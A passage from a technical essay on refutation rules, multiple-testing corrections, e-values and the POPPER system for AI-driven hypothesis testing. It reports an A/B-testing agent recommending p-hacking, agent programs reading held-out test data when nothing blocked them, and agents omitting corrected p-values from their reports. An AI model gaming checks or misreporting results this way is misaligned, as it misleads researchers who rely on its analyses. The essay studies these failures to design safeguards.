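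As a precaution, the teams tuned their analyses of the scans and magnetic recordings on a third of the data, fixed them, and then ran them on the rest. They didn't do this with the electrode recordings, which are rare and hard to collect, and the finding that the second response was missing rests mainly on those recordings.

Supporters of both theories disputed what the failures meant. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of workspace theory, suggested that participants had moved on to other thoughts before each image disappeared, so they were never conscious of it vanishing. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* adds that the experiment confirmed several of the theory's predictions but could not test the most central ones because every image was clearly visible. Supporters of integrated information theory blamed the small number of electrodes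 and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

The objection about electrodes is reasonable. Changing the frequency after seeing the results creates a new prediction, which needs its own test and can't save the old one from refutation. Dehaene's reply points out that the criteria assumed people stay conscious of an image until it disappears. Dehaene also proposed checking this assumption by making the disappearance more noticeable, for instance by having the object slide behind a screen.

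Agreeing on the criteria in advance made it clear which predictions had failed, but not how much of each theory failed with them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, while Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) argues that the experiment tested ideas about how the brain implements each theory, not its core claims. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give an overall verdict. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* questions whether projects that take years and cost millions will eliminate theories if theorists can revise them after each result. A refutation rule would be more useful if it also stated which part of the hypothesis the Proposer would give up after a failure.

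The consortium also chose a lenient standard, under which success on any one tested feature was usually enough to avoid failure. This makes false refutations rarer but lets more false predictions survive. For example, integrated information theory passed on duration even though information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a formal way to combine such mixed results. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from another contest between theories of consciousness, describes a plan to do this by using Bayesian statistics to compare the theories' registered predictions.

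### Preregistering a choice that favours failure

Bryan and colleagues, who defended the voter study, object that replicators can preregister choices that make an effect hard to find. Their examples, which would all look rigorous in a registry, include an unnecessarily strict significance level, an overcautious estimate of the standard error, and a model with too many covariates, like the one in the voter dispute.

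Under the non-detection rule they are right, because all these choices lower power. The exclusion rule removes most of the benefit, because a stricter α or a larger standard error raises the upper bound and makes it less likely to fall below δ. A replicator who preregisters such choices is more likely to get an inconclusive result than a refutation.

The exclusion rule gives no such protection against choices that shrink the effect itself. Suppose the Test designer preregisters half the dose of X, so the true rise is 1 point instead of 2. The rule then falsely refutes the hypothesis about 20% of the time with 20 batches per group and 80% of the time with 200, because the larger experiment measures the effect of the wrong dose more precisely.

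Bryan and colleagues give a real example from research on charitable giving. In the original study, researchers mailed letters asking for donations, and 11.8% of recipients gave. A replication used a mass email, and fewer than 0.002% gave. The wording of a message can't make a detectable difference when almost nobody responds to any version. If the hypothesis had predicted a rise of at least one percentage point, the email experiment would easily have ruled that out.

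The plan therefore has to specify the dose and setting that the prediction applies to, and a sign that the experiment worked, such as a minimum donation rate in the comparison group. A test that falls below that minimum is inconclusive. The Proposer should approve these conditions beforehand, and can't use them as an excuse afterwards.

### Advance commitments for AI agents

*ULTRADISCOVERY* measured whether it helps AI agents to state what they expect before each test. Each agent learns a theory that turns out to be false, then has 200 actions in a simulated world to work out the real law. In the version described earlier, where the agent predicts a result for each candidate explanation, the system also screens the next test according to which explanations that test could refute.

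In this version, stating outcomes in advance made agents much more likely to experiment. Runs without a single intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But agents didn't get much better at finding the right explanation. They made only 0.26 more of the 18 possible discoveries per run, a gain small enough to be chance. The benchmark can't show whether stating outcomes in advance also prevents false refutations, because the theory the agents start with is false.

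When a language model labels the data, a researcher can get around ordinary preregistration by privately trying many prompts on an already available model, then preregistering the one that gave the desired answer. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers preregister the prompts, settings, analysis and eligibility criteria for future models, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards.

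Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (there should be none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days (about half the time). Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, a combination that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. In a preregistered test on Grok 4.20, six of the seven combinations that had produced false results on the previous model did not produce them again.

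The diet figure may overstate the protection. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, but picking at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Some of those results may have been due to luck and would have disappeared on any rerun, although they report that the protection remained substantial in several stress tests.

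These were searches for an effect that wasn't there, so they correspond to false refutations under the departure rule. A prompt that hides a real effect probably carries over to a new model more easily, because a vague prompt that produces careless labels on one model may well produce them on the next.

Preregistration also can't stop an agent from searching the data once the experiment is running. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff interpret experiments on the company's products. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and these requests occasionally worked.

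Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after seeing the data, and experiments that someone extended after looking at the results. Staff can explore freely when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began. Daley and colleagues do not report how many improper searches the audit catches or misses.

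A laboratory could apply the same division to a Test designer, who would be free to search old data for weak points in the Proposer's hypothesis. Any failure found this way would justify writing a refutation rule and running a new test, but only the new test could refute the hypothesis.

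## Controlling the error rate across a family of tests

Fixing the refutation rule in advance limits the chance of a false refutation to 5% for one test, but the chance grows with more tests. A Test designer who registers twenty independent tests of a true hypothesis, and needs only one failure to refute it, can still do so up to 64% of the time. The usual remedy is to make every test stricter, so that the chance of at least one false refutation among all the tests stays at 5%. This chance is called the family-wise error rate, and the family is the set of tests that share the 5% limit.

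### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

Suppose the Proposer claims that X leaves the product unchanged, and the Test designer compares five properties of batches made with and without it. The p-values are 0.004 for purity, 0.011 for colour, 0.02 for melting point, 0.03 for water content and 0.3 for density. Without a correction, the first four would be significant at the 5% level. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains three ways to correct the p-values.

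The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. Here the threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only purity is significant. The correction works because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate tests' chances, which is at most 5 × 1% = 5%. This holds no matter how the tests are correlated.

The Šidák correction uses the threshold that makes the family-wise error rate exactly 5% when k tests are independent:

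threshold = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

For five tests this is 0.0102, so again only purity is significant. The gain over Bonferroni is small, and the error rate can go above 5% if the p-values are negatively correlated.

Holm's method starts with the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes it after each rejection:

1. The smallest p-value, 0.004, is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, so Holm rejects "purity is unchanged".
2. Four tests remain. The next p-value, 0.011, is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so Holm also rejects "colour is unchanged".
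3. Three tests remain. The next p-value, 0.02, is above 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so Holm stops and rejects nothing more.

Holm's method can relax the threshold because a false rejection requires a true null hypothesis. If X changed the purity, at most four of the null hypotheses are true, and four chances of 1.25% also add up to 5%. If X didn't change the purity, the first rejection was already false, and a second false rejection can't raise the chance of making at least one.

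Holm's method rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects and sometimes more, but the difference is often small. In Hemerik's example of 279 tests on house prices in Ames, Iowa, both methods rejected the same 36 null hypotheses.

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when tests are strongly positively correlated. With twenty copies of the same test, Bonferroni cuts the chance of a false rejection from 5% to 0.25% and greatly reduces power. A permutation test, like the one Bryan and colleagues ran on their 1,200 voter models, loses less power because it accounts for how often correlated tests fail together.

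### Many tests of one hypothesis

The five null hypotheses about the product are all predictions of a single claim. If the claim is true, all five are true, and rejecting any of them is a false refutation. Limiting the chance of rejecting at least one of them to 5% when the claim is true therefore limits the chance of a false refutation to 5%.

Holm's first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so the two methods always agree on whether to refute the claim and are equally likely to refute it falsely. Holm's second rejection only adds the finding that colour changed as well as purity.

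Weak control limits the family-wise error rate when every null hypothesis is true, while strong control limits it whichever ones are true. Weak control is enough to protect a true claim from false refutation. Strong control matters when the claim is false and the laboratory wants to know which part to revise. If X changes purity but not colour, the laboratory would be right to refute "unchanged", but a false rejection for colour would send the Proposer looking for an effect that doesn't exist.

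*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, has the same structure. A suite of test scenarios fails if any scenario fails, passes only if all pass, and is otherwise inconclusive. *AgentAssay* applies Holm's method across the scenarios. If a scenario fails when its null hypothesis is rejected, Bonferroni would fail the same suites, but Holm can find more of the faulty scenarios in them.

Because the verdict concerns all five predictions, the laboratory can also test them together. Simes' test compares the smallest p-value with α/5, the second smallest with 2α/5, and so on, and rejects if any p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose the p-values had been 0.012, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3. Simes' test would refute the claim because 0.015 is below its threshold of 0.02, while Bonferroni and Holm would reject nothing. The result would show that at least one prediction is false, but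 not which one. Some kinds of dependence between tests invalidate Simes' test, though Hemerik considers it usually valid in practice. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, can be even more powerful when many predictions fail by similar amounts. But it tends to refute true claims too often when tests are positively correlated, as tests on the same batches often are.

### When correction causes false refutations

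Correcting for twenty tests makes false refutations even more common under the non-detection rule than correcting for five did in an earlier example. Suppose the Test designer runs twenty tests of "X raises yield", each two-sided with 80% power, and applies Bonferroni. The threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which lowers the power of each test from 80% to about 41%. The chance that a test falsely refutes the hypothesis therefore rises from 20% to about 59%.

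| Rule | False refutation per test, α = 0.05 | Per test, α = 0.0025 | At least one in 20 independent tests, α = 0.05 | At least one in 20, α = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure rule | 5% | 0.25% | 64% | 4.9% |
| Exclusion rule, true effect exactly δ | 5% | 0.25% | 64% | 4.9% |
| Non-detection rule, 80% power at α = 0.05 | 20% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The correction backfires because α here limits only the chance of wrongly accepting that X works. If the hypothesis has to pass all twenty tests, that chance is already tiny, since all twenty would have to be false positives.

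The US drug regulator, the FDA, makes a similar distinction in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance on trials that measure several outcomes. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a company needs a plan for controlling false positives if success on any one outcome would be enough to show that the drug works, but not if the drug must succeed on every outcome. The FDA warns that requiring success on every outcome can make a trial more likely to miss a real benefit. A test designer who uses the non-detection rule and counts any single failure as a refutation also requires success on every outcome, so the laboratory should worry about missed effects.

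The loss of power can be large in genetics, where genome-wide studies test so many variants that their significance thresholds are around 0.0000001. A test with 80% power at the 5% level would have less than 1% power at that threshold. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* concludes that Bonferroni may do little harm with tens of thousands of participants but greatly increases missed effects in smaller studies. Those missed effects are tolerable if geneticists treat a non-significant variant as unresolved, but under the non-detection rule they would declare that it has no effect.

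The exclusion rule also has a drawback, but it affects the Test designer, who needs more batches to keep the same power after correction. Suppose X does nothing, δ is half a standard deviation and each test has 64 batches per group. An uncorrected test correctly refutes the Proposer's claim 88% of the time. After correction for twenty tests, this drops to 51%, and most of the other results are inconclusive. Restoring the 88% would take about 127 batches per group. Any stated power should therefore be calculated at the corrected threshold, as in the formulas for brain scans in *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging*.

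### What belongs to the family

A correction depends on the number of tests in the family, so a Test designer can weaken it by making the family look smaller. Suppose the designer runs twenty independent tests of a true claim under the departure rule. With the correct threshold of 0.0025, the chance of a false refutation is about 5%. If the designer reports them as four sessions of five tests, each session uses a threshold of 0.01, and the chance rises to 18%. Running all twenty but reporting only the five with the lowest p-values also raises it to 18%. Treating each test as its own session brings the chance back to 64%.

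The laboratory could define the family in several ways, and each leaves a different way around it.

| Family | What the 5% limits | How a Test designer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| All tests of one hypothesis | The chance of falsely refuting that hypothesis | Leave tests out of the count, or reword the hypothesis and start again |
| All tests by one Test designer | The chance that this designer falsely refutes anything | Pass tests to a second designer or a fresh copy of the same agent |
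| All tests on one dataset | The chance of any false refutation from that dataset | Collect many small datasets |
| All tests in one reward period | The chance of any false refutation in that period | Spread the tests over several periods |

It seems best to define a family of tests by the hypothesis they test, because a false refutation is an error about a hypothesis. The family should then include every test of that hypothesis, regardless of who ran it or what data they used. Otherwise, twenty copies of an agent could each test the same true claim once at the 5% level without correcting for the other nineteen tests.

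A single family that covers all of one designer's work also protects each hypothesis, but it reduces power far more. If a designer tests 100 hypotheses five times each, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 with a separate family for each hypothesis and 0.0001 with a single family. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has 59% power at 0.01 and 14% at 0.0001, so with a single family the Test designer would miss most false claims.

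The Proposer can also make a false hypothesis much harder to refute by adding pointless tests. Adding 95 of them to a family of five lowers the threshold for each test from 0.01 to 0.0005. One remedy is to divide the 5% unequally, since Bonferroni's argument requires only that the shares add up to 5%. The laboratory could give 3% to the purity test and 0.5% to each of the other four. A test added later would get nothing unless the plan had reserved a share for it.

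Fixing the number of tests in advance is difficult if nobody knows how many a hypothesis will eventually face. E-values avoid this requirement because they measure evidence in a way that lets it accumulate over later tests.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues studied sometimes corrected their own p-values, but the agents chose which family of tests to correct for after seeing the data. A valid family would also include the analyses that an agent would have reported if the data had been different.

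In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on subsamples, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. In 200 runs on the full data with the treatment labels shuffled, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252. Between 25% and 36% of the reruns reported an analysis that wasn't among the original 26.

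The list of 26 analyses was therefore too short for a valid correction, but correcting for it still made the finding non-significant. Across the reruns, the agent reported 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to the maximum of 1. The replay method, which measures how far the agent's choice depended on the results, gave 0.053. Under the non-detection rule, Holm's 0.70 would look like a decisive refutation of the claim that the minimum wage changed employment, although most of the increase from 0.027 reflects how many analyses the agent happened to count.

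Agents also apply corrections inconsistently. In the simulations where every effect was zero, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected nearly all of their significant findings, typically adjusting for more than 300 tests. GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its own. But none of the four ever returned the corrected p-value as its answer, and only 7% to 25% of their reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in the opening.

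In another simulation, which had a real effect of moderate size, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis on 49 datasets. It corrected for 18 tests on 40 of them and made no correction on the other nine. The effect stayed significant on 30 datasets, but would have stayed significant on 39 with a correction based on how the agent selects that analysis. Under the non-detection rule, the agent's own corrections would therefore have produced 19 false refutations instead of 10.

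### False discovery rate for a stream of hypotheses

A laboratory that tests thousands of different hypotheses may accept a few false refutations if most of its refutations are right. It can then control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are false. If R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones,

false discovery rate = expected value of V / max(R, 1)

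The maximum makes the ratio zero when there are no rejections. Under the departure or exclusion rule, each rejection is a refutation, so a 5% false discovery rate means that on average at most 5% of the laboratory's refutations are false.

This protects the laboratory's overall record, but doesn't limit the risk to any one hypothesis. A Test designer could refute 95 obviously false claims and five true ones and still have a false share of only 5%. Repeated tests of a true hypothesis are easier to hide in a stream with many obviously false claims. To prevent this, the laboratory could first combine all tests of each hypothesis into one p-value, for example by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The five product tests would give 5 × 0.004 = 0.02, and "X leaves the product unchanged" would enter the stream once, with that p-value.

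Many methods for controlling the false discovery rate need all the p-values before they give any verdict. In an automated laboratory, hypotheses arrive one at a time. LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which Javanmard and Montanari introduced, handles this by treating the error rate as a budget. Sargsyan builds it into a system for AI scientists. The threshold for test t is

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (γ_(t−τ) summed over all earlier rejections, where τ is the position of each)

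W₀ is the starting budget, and the γ values are fixed shares that add up to no more than 1 and mostly get smaller over time. Each rejection adds α − W₀ to the budget, which LORD spreads over later tests. In Sargsyan's worked example, α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.005, and the first share, γ₁, is about 0.054.

| Test | p-value | LORD threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | Not rejected |
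| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Rejected |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.00290 | Not rejected |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.00093 | Not rejected |

The threshold for test 1 is 0.054 × 0.005. The threshold for test 2 is about 0.054 × 0.045 from the rejection in test 1, plus a little from the starting budget. Test 2's p-value would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

A test designer can exploit these rewards by choosing the order of the hypotheses. With the same settings, the threshold for the eleventh hypothesis is about 0.005 after ten rejections in a row, but only about 0.00002 after ten tests without a rejection. Putting ten hypotheses that are easy to reject first therefore makes a false refutation of the eleventh almost 300 times as likely, though its chance is still only 0.5%.

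In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of the null hypotheses were false. Testing each at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate of 41%, and LORD reduced this to 1.1%. But LORD found only 29% of the real effects, compared with 64% for the uncorrected tests. Using LORD with the non-detection rule would have falsely refuted 71% of the hypotheses that correctly predicted an effect.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON, which keeps a running error budget like LORD but also uses the large p-values to estimate how many null hypotheses are true. This estimate lets SAFFRON allocate more of the budget to hypotheses that look promising.

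### The proof in Lean and its conditions

Sargsyan proved LORD's guarantee in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. The proof mainly uses the fact that a true null hypothesis tested at a threshold of 0.002 has a 0.2% chance of being falsely rejected, so adding up the thresholds for all the true null hypotheses gives the expected number of false rejections. LORD starts with a budget of W₀ for its thresholds and adds α − W₀ for each rejection, so after R rejections the thresholds add up to at most α × max(R, 1).

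The Lean proof shows that, for LORD as the system runs it, the expected number of false rejections is at most α times the expected value of max(R, 1). It also proves a stricter guarantee, which bounds the expected share of rejections that are false, but only when thresholds don't depend on earlier rejections. For LORD's usual thresholds, the stricter guarantee relies on Javanmard and Montanari's original proof. Both Lean results assume that the laboratory fixes the number of tests in advance, so they don't cover a Test designer who stops when the results look good.

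An implementation has to meet four conditions:

- **Valid p-values.** A true null hypothesis must give a p-value of 0.05 or lower no more than 5% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold.
- **Thresholds based only on the past.** The system can't look at a new p-value before setting its threshold. Sargsyan's program enforces this through the types in its code.
- **Independence from earlier results.** An agent may choose its next hypothesis after seeing the last verdict, so Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own part of the held-out data. This leaves less data, and so less power, for each test.
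- **No overspending.** Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic must not let a threshold exceed the remaining budget. Sargsyan verified this separately for up to 10,000 tests, provided that the budget includes a small safety margin.

An instruction alone is not enough to keep held-out data separate. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs that maximised accuracy on the held-out data, and told it to load any of that data it could find. All 99 working programs read the held-out file when nothing blocked them, but none could read it when run in an isolated environment without the file. The released system does not yet run agents' code in that environment.

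Sargsyan enforces three of the four conditions but assumes the fourth, that the p-values are valid. In one case study, three proposed improvements to a wine classifier passed LORD's thresholds with p-values below 0.0001, which came from a common test that reuses overlapping parts of the data. LORD calculated its thresholds correctly, but the p-values it received were wrong. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1. In simulations, the common test rejected true null hypotheses 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

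### How often agents get the p-value wrong

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and statistics courses. An agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a test, and reports a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The 222 hard tasks need more careful methods or contain planted problems such as extreme values.

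The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the reference analysis, and how often its p-value was also close. If the reference p-value is 0.05, anything from about 0.014 to 0.144 counts as close.

| Model | Easy: correct verdict | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: correct verdict | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 54% | 47% | 26% |
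| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |

The team trained Fisher-R1-14B, a much smaller model, on simulated tasks. The reward was weighted 90% on getting close to the correct p-value and 10% on reaching the correct verdict. Before this training, the model reached the correct verdict on 52% of the hard tasks.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity. It identified a few extreme values but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and those values made the result highly significant. The relationship was not significant in a rank-based test. Under the departure rule, the regression would have refuted the claim that mutation count and purity are unrelated, and the result would probably have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

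P-Bench doesn't show how many wrong verdicts are false refutations, because its scores combine mistaken rejections, missed effects and answers that the scoring program couldn't read. An agent can also lose marks for a defensible analysis that differs from the reference. Each task involves one hypothesis, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can correct for testing several.

Newer models may do better. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on new simulated data with no effects, the programs rejected between 4.1% and 5.9% of true null hypotheses, close to the intended 5%. However, these tasks were easier because the data came from a randomised trial and the instructions specified the general method.

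## Adding up evidence when the number of tests is open

A test designer who has finished five tests may want a sixth, and another laboratory may add a seventh years later. E-values allow for this because researchers can multiply the evidence so far by the e-value from each new test, and the threshold for refutation stays the same however many tests there are. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, the name is a few years old, but the underlying mathematics is much older.

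### Betting against the hypothesis

Suppose the Proposer claims that X leaves purity unchanged, and the Test designer bets against the claim with a starting capital of 1 unit. The laboratory makes batches in pairs, one with X and one without. If the claim is true, each batch is equally likely to be the purer of the two. Before each pair is made, the Test designer bets half the current capital at even odds that the batch with X will be less pure. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

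Those two factors average 1, so if the claim is true, the Test designer can't expect to make money. If X lowers purity, wins will outnumber losses and the capital will grow. Winning 16 of 20 pairs turns 1 unit into 41, while winning 10 of 20 leaves 0.06.

An e-value is the factor by which a bet against the null hypothesis multiplies the player's capital. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes testing as a series of such bets, in which the player can choose each bet after seeing all the earlier results.

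The laboratory refutes the claim if the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. Ville's inequality states that if the claim is true, the chance of *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the Test designer makes at most N bets and quits as soon as the capital reaches 20.
2. No bet has a positive expected profit, and a clever choice of when to quit can't change that. The expected final capital is therefore at most 1.
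3. Let P be the chance of reaching 20. The games that reach it contribute at least 20 × P to the expected final capital, and the other games contribute at least zero.
4. So 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%. This is true for every N, so it is also true with no limit on the number of bets.

The Test designer can therefore check the capital after every pair and stop or continue at will, without raising the chance of a false refutation above 5%. If the designer instead ran an ordinary 5% significance test at each check, that chance would be 37% after 100 checks.

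### Turning p-values into e-values

Most statistical tests produce a p-value, which the laboratory can convert with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of e is exactly 1. At κ = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5/√p, so a p-value below 0.25 increases the capital and a larger one reduces it.

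Suppose the Test designer runs twenty tests of "X leaves purity unchanged". One gives p = 0.05 and the other nineteen give p = 0.5. The first multiplies the capital by 2.24 and each of the others multiplies it by 0.71, so the final capital is

2.24 × 0.71¹⁹ ≈ 0.003

The claim is far from refuted. Even if the Test designer reported only the test with p = 0.05, the capital would be 2.24, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

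Leaving out losing tests still invalidates the guarantee. If the Test designer runs twenty independent tests of a true claim and drops every one with a p-value above 0.25, the remaining tests can only increase the capital. The chance of reaching 20 is then about 32% instead of at most 5%, and with enough tests it approaches certainty. Starting again with a fresh unit after a run of losses also leaves out the losing tests. A Test designer with a capital of 0.003 would need to multiply it more than 6,000 times to refute the claim, and so has a strong incentive to start again. The laboratory therefore needs a complete record of the tests, although it doesn't need to know their number in advance.

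The laboratory also has to fix κ before seeing the data. A p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of about 2.3 at κ = 0.9, 50 at κ = 0.5 and 398 at κ = 0.1. A small κ is an aggressive bet, which greatly increases the capital when p-values are tiny and greatly reduces it when they are ordinary. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) accepts that e-values solve the problem of sampling until a result is significant, but questions whether they measure evidence. The objection is fair, because the same data can give very different e-values depending on the bet. A capital of 0.003 means that this series of bets lost money, not that the claim is true.

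With this conversion, the real chance of a false refutation is well below 5%. At κ = 0.5, the capital usually jumps past 20, and it averages 40 when it first reaches or passes that threshold. Since the expected capital is 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is 1/40, or 2.5%. De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, give a general formula for the gap between 5% and the real chance. It combines the overshoot, any expected losses in the bets, and the capital left over in games that end without reaching the threshold.

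### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER, the system by Huang and colleagues that tries to falsify null hypotheses, uses e-values to combine its results. To test whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, for example, it repeats four steps:

1. A design agent proposes an experiment, such as checking whether the activity of the two genes rises and falls together across tissues. It sees descriptions of the available datasets and the results of earlier tests, and revises its proposal if the test looks redundant, impractical or irrelevant.
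2. A second language model scores the experiment's relevance to the main hypothesis from 0.1 to 1. If the score is too low, POPPER discards the experiment and asks for another.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it runs another test, until it reaches a maximum number.

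POPPER asks its agents for p-values because language models at the time were good at producing valid p-values but not e-values, according to a talk by Jin, one of the system's creators (*POPPER*, 2025). Huang and colleagues also tried having a model estimate the evidence directly, but the error rate rose to 15% and 18% on two of their three benchmarks, above the 10% limit.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

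- **Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment must also be true.
- **Valid evidence at each step.** Each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1, given all the data used earlier. Jin says that this holds if POPPER doesn't reuse data, chooses each dataset without looking at its contents, and analyses it correctly.
- **No looking ahead.** The decision to stop can depend only on the results so far.

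One question in the ZAP70 example is how to count a test that fails to run. POPPER reports a final e-value of 30.78, which the calculation below closely reproduces.

| Round | p-value | Factor (κ = 0.5) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | None, the test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The product matches only if the failed third round counts as 0.5, the same as a p-value of 1. POPPER's published algorithm leaves failed tests out, which would give about 61. Both figures pass the threshold of 10, so the verdict is the same. Leaving failures out is safe only if they are unrelated to the results. Counting them as 0.5 is safer because no p-value gives a lower factor, so an agent can't gain by calling a disappointing test a technical failure.

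### POPPER's error rate and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than today's, and set α at 10%. One of their three benchmarks, DiscoveryBench, has 86 true hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology and biology. The other two benchmarks cover which genes regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, and their answers come from laboratory experiments that switched genes on or off. To measure false validations, the team shuffled columns in the data so that every null hypothesis was true.

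| Method | Measure | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | False validations | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| POPPER | Power | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | False validations | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | Power | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | False validations | 31% | 26% | 17% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | Power | 74% | 80% | 65% |

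Without the relevance check, the error rate rose to 0.34 on interleukin-2 and 0.30 on interferon-gamma. Irrelevant experiments broke the implication assumption, even though the arithmetic was the same. If an experiment's null hypothesis can be false while the main null is true, rejecting the experiment's null gives no valid evidence for the main hypothesis.

POPPER's full version stayed close to its 10% limit, although some of its p-values were probably invalid. It ran at most three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the other benchmarks. With valid p-values and κ = 0.5, the chance of reaching a threshold of 10 is about 1% within three tests and 2% within five. The measured rates are several times higher, which suggests that some tests violated the assumptions but the method was conservative enough to keep the rates near the limit.

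One of the published examples shows how this can happen. To test whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2, POPPER correlated the activity of the two genes across tissues and got p = 0.031. It then compared the tissues where each gene was active (p = 0.183) and repeated the correlation while adjusting for a third gene (p = 0.028). All three tests used the same table of gene activity, so the third largely repeated the evidence from the first. Multiplying the three e-values gives 9.9, just short of the threshold. Averaging e-values is valid even when they share data, so if the laboratory had planned exactly these three tests, it could have used the average instead, which is only 2.3.

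POPPER also misinterpreted a result when testing the gene RAB39A. The plan was to check whether genetic variants near the gene affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether variants affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It found a highly significant association, which wasn't evidence about interleukin-2, and POPPER validated a false hypothesis. Of 128 failed runs, 36% involved a misinterpreted p-value and 17% tested a null hypothesis that the main null hypothesis didn't imply. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed with human checkers on 93% of the runs they reviewed.

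POPPER's error rate and power also depend on the model it uses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER falsely validated 78% of the null hypotheses about interleukin-2. With OpenAI's o1 it falsely validated only 3%, but its power fell to 34%.

Huang and colleagues also report that POPPER matched nine human experts while working almost ten times faster. They found no significant difference in error rate or power, but they used only nine true and nine false hypotheses. A comparison that small could have missed even a large difference, so it is still unclear whether POPPER is as accurate as the experts.

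### What POPPER's guarantee leaves out

POPPER tries to falsify the *null* hypothesis, so its α limits only false validations. Its power on the three benchmarks is 58% to 64%, so it fails to validate 36% to 42% of the true hypotheses. If unvalidated hypotheses are treated as refuted, all of these are false refutations.

POPPER's own summary step treats inconclusive results as refutations. Its prompt tells a language model to answer "True" or "False", and to answer "False" whenever the experiments fail to reject the null hypothesis, even if the model would otherwise answer "True". This stops the model from overriding the experimental results, but with o1, about two thirds of the true hypotheses about interleukin-2 would get the verdict "False". Adding "inconclusive" as a third answer would solve this problem without changing POPPER's guarantee.

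Huang and colleagues found that POPPER's power rose with the maximum number of tests, so POPPER would label more true hypotheses "False" if the maximum were lower.

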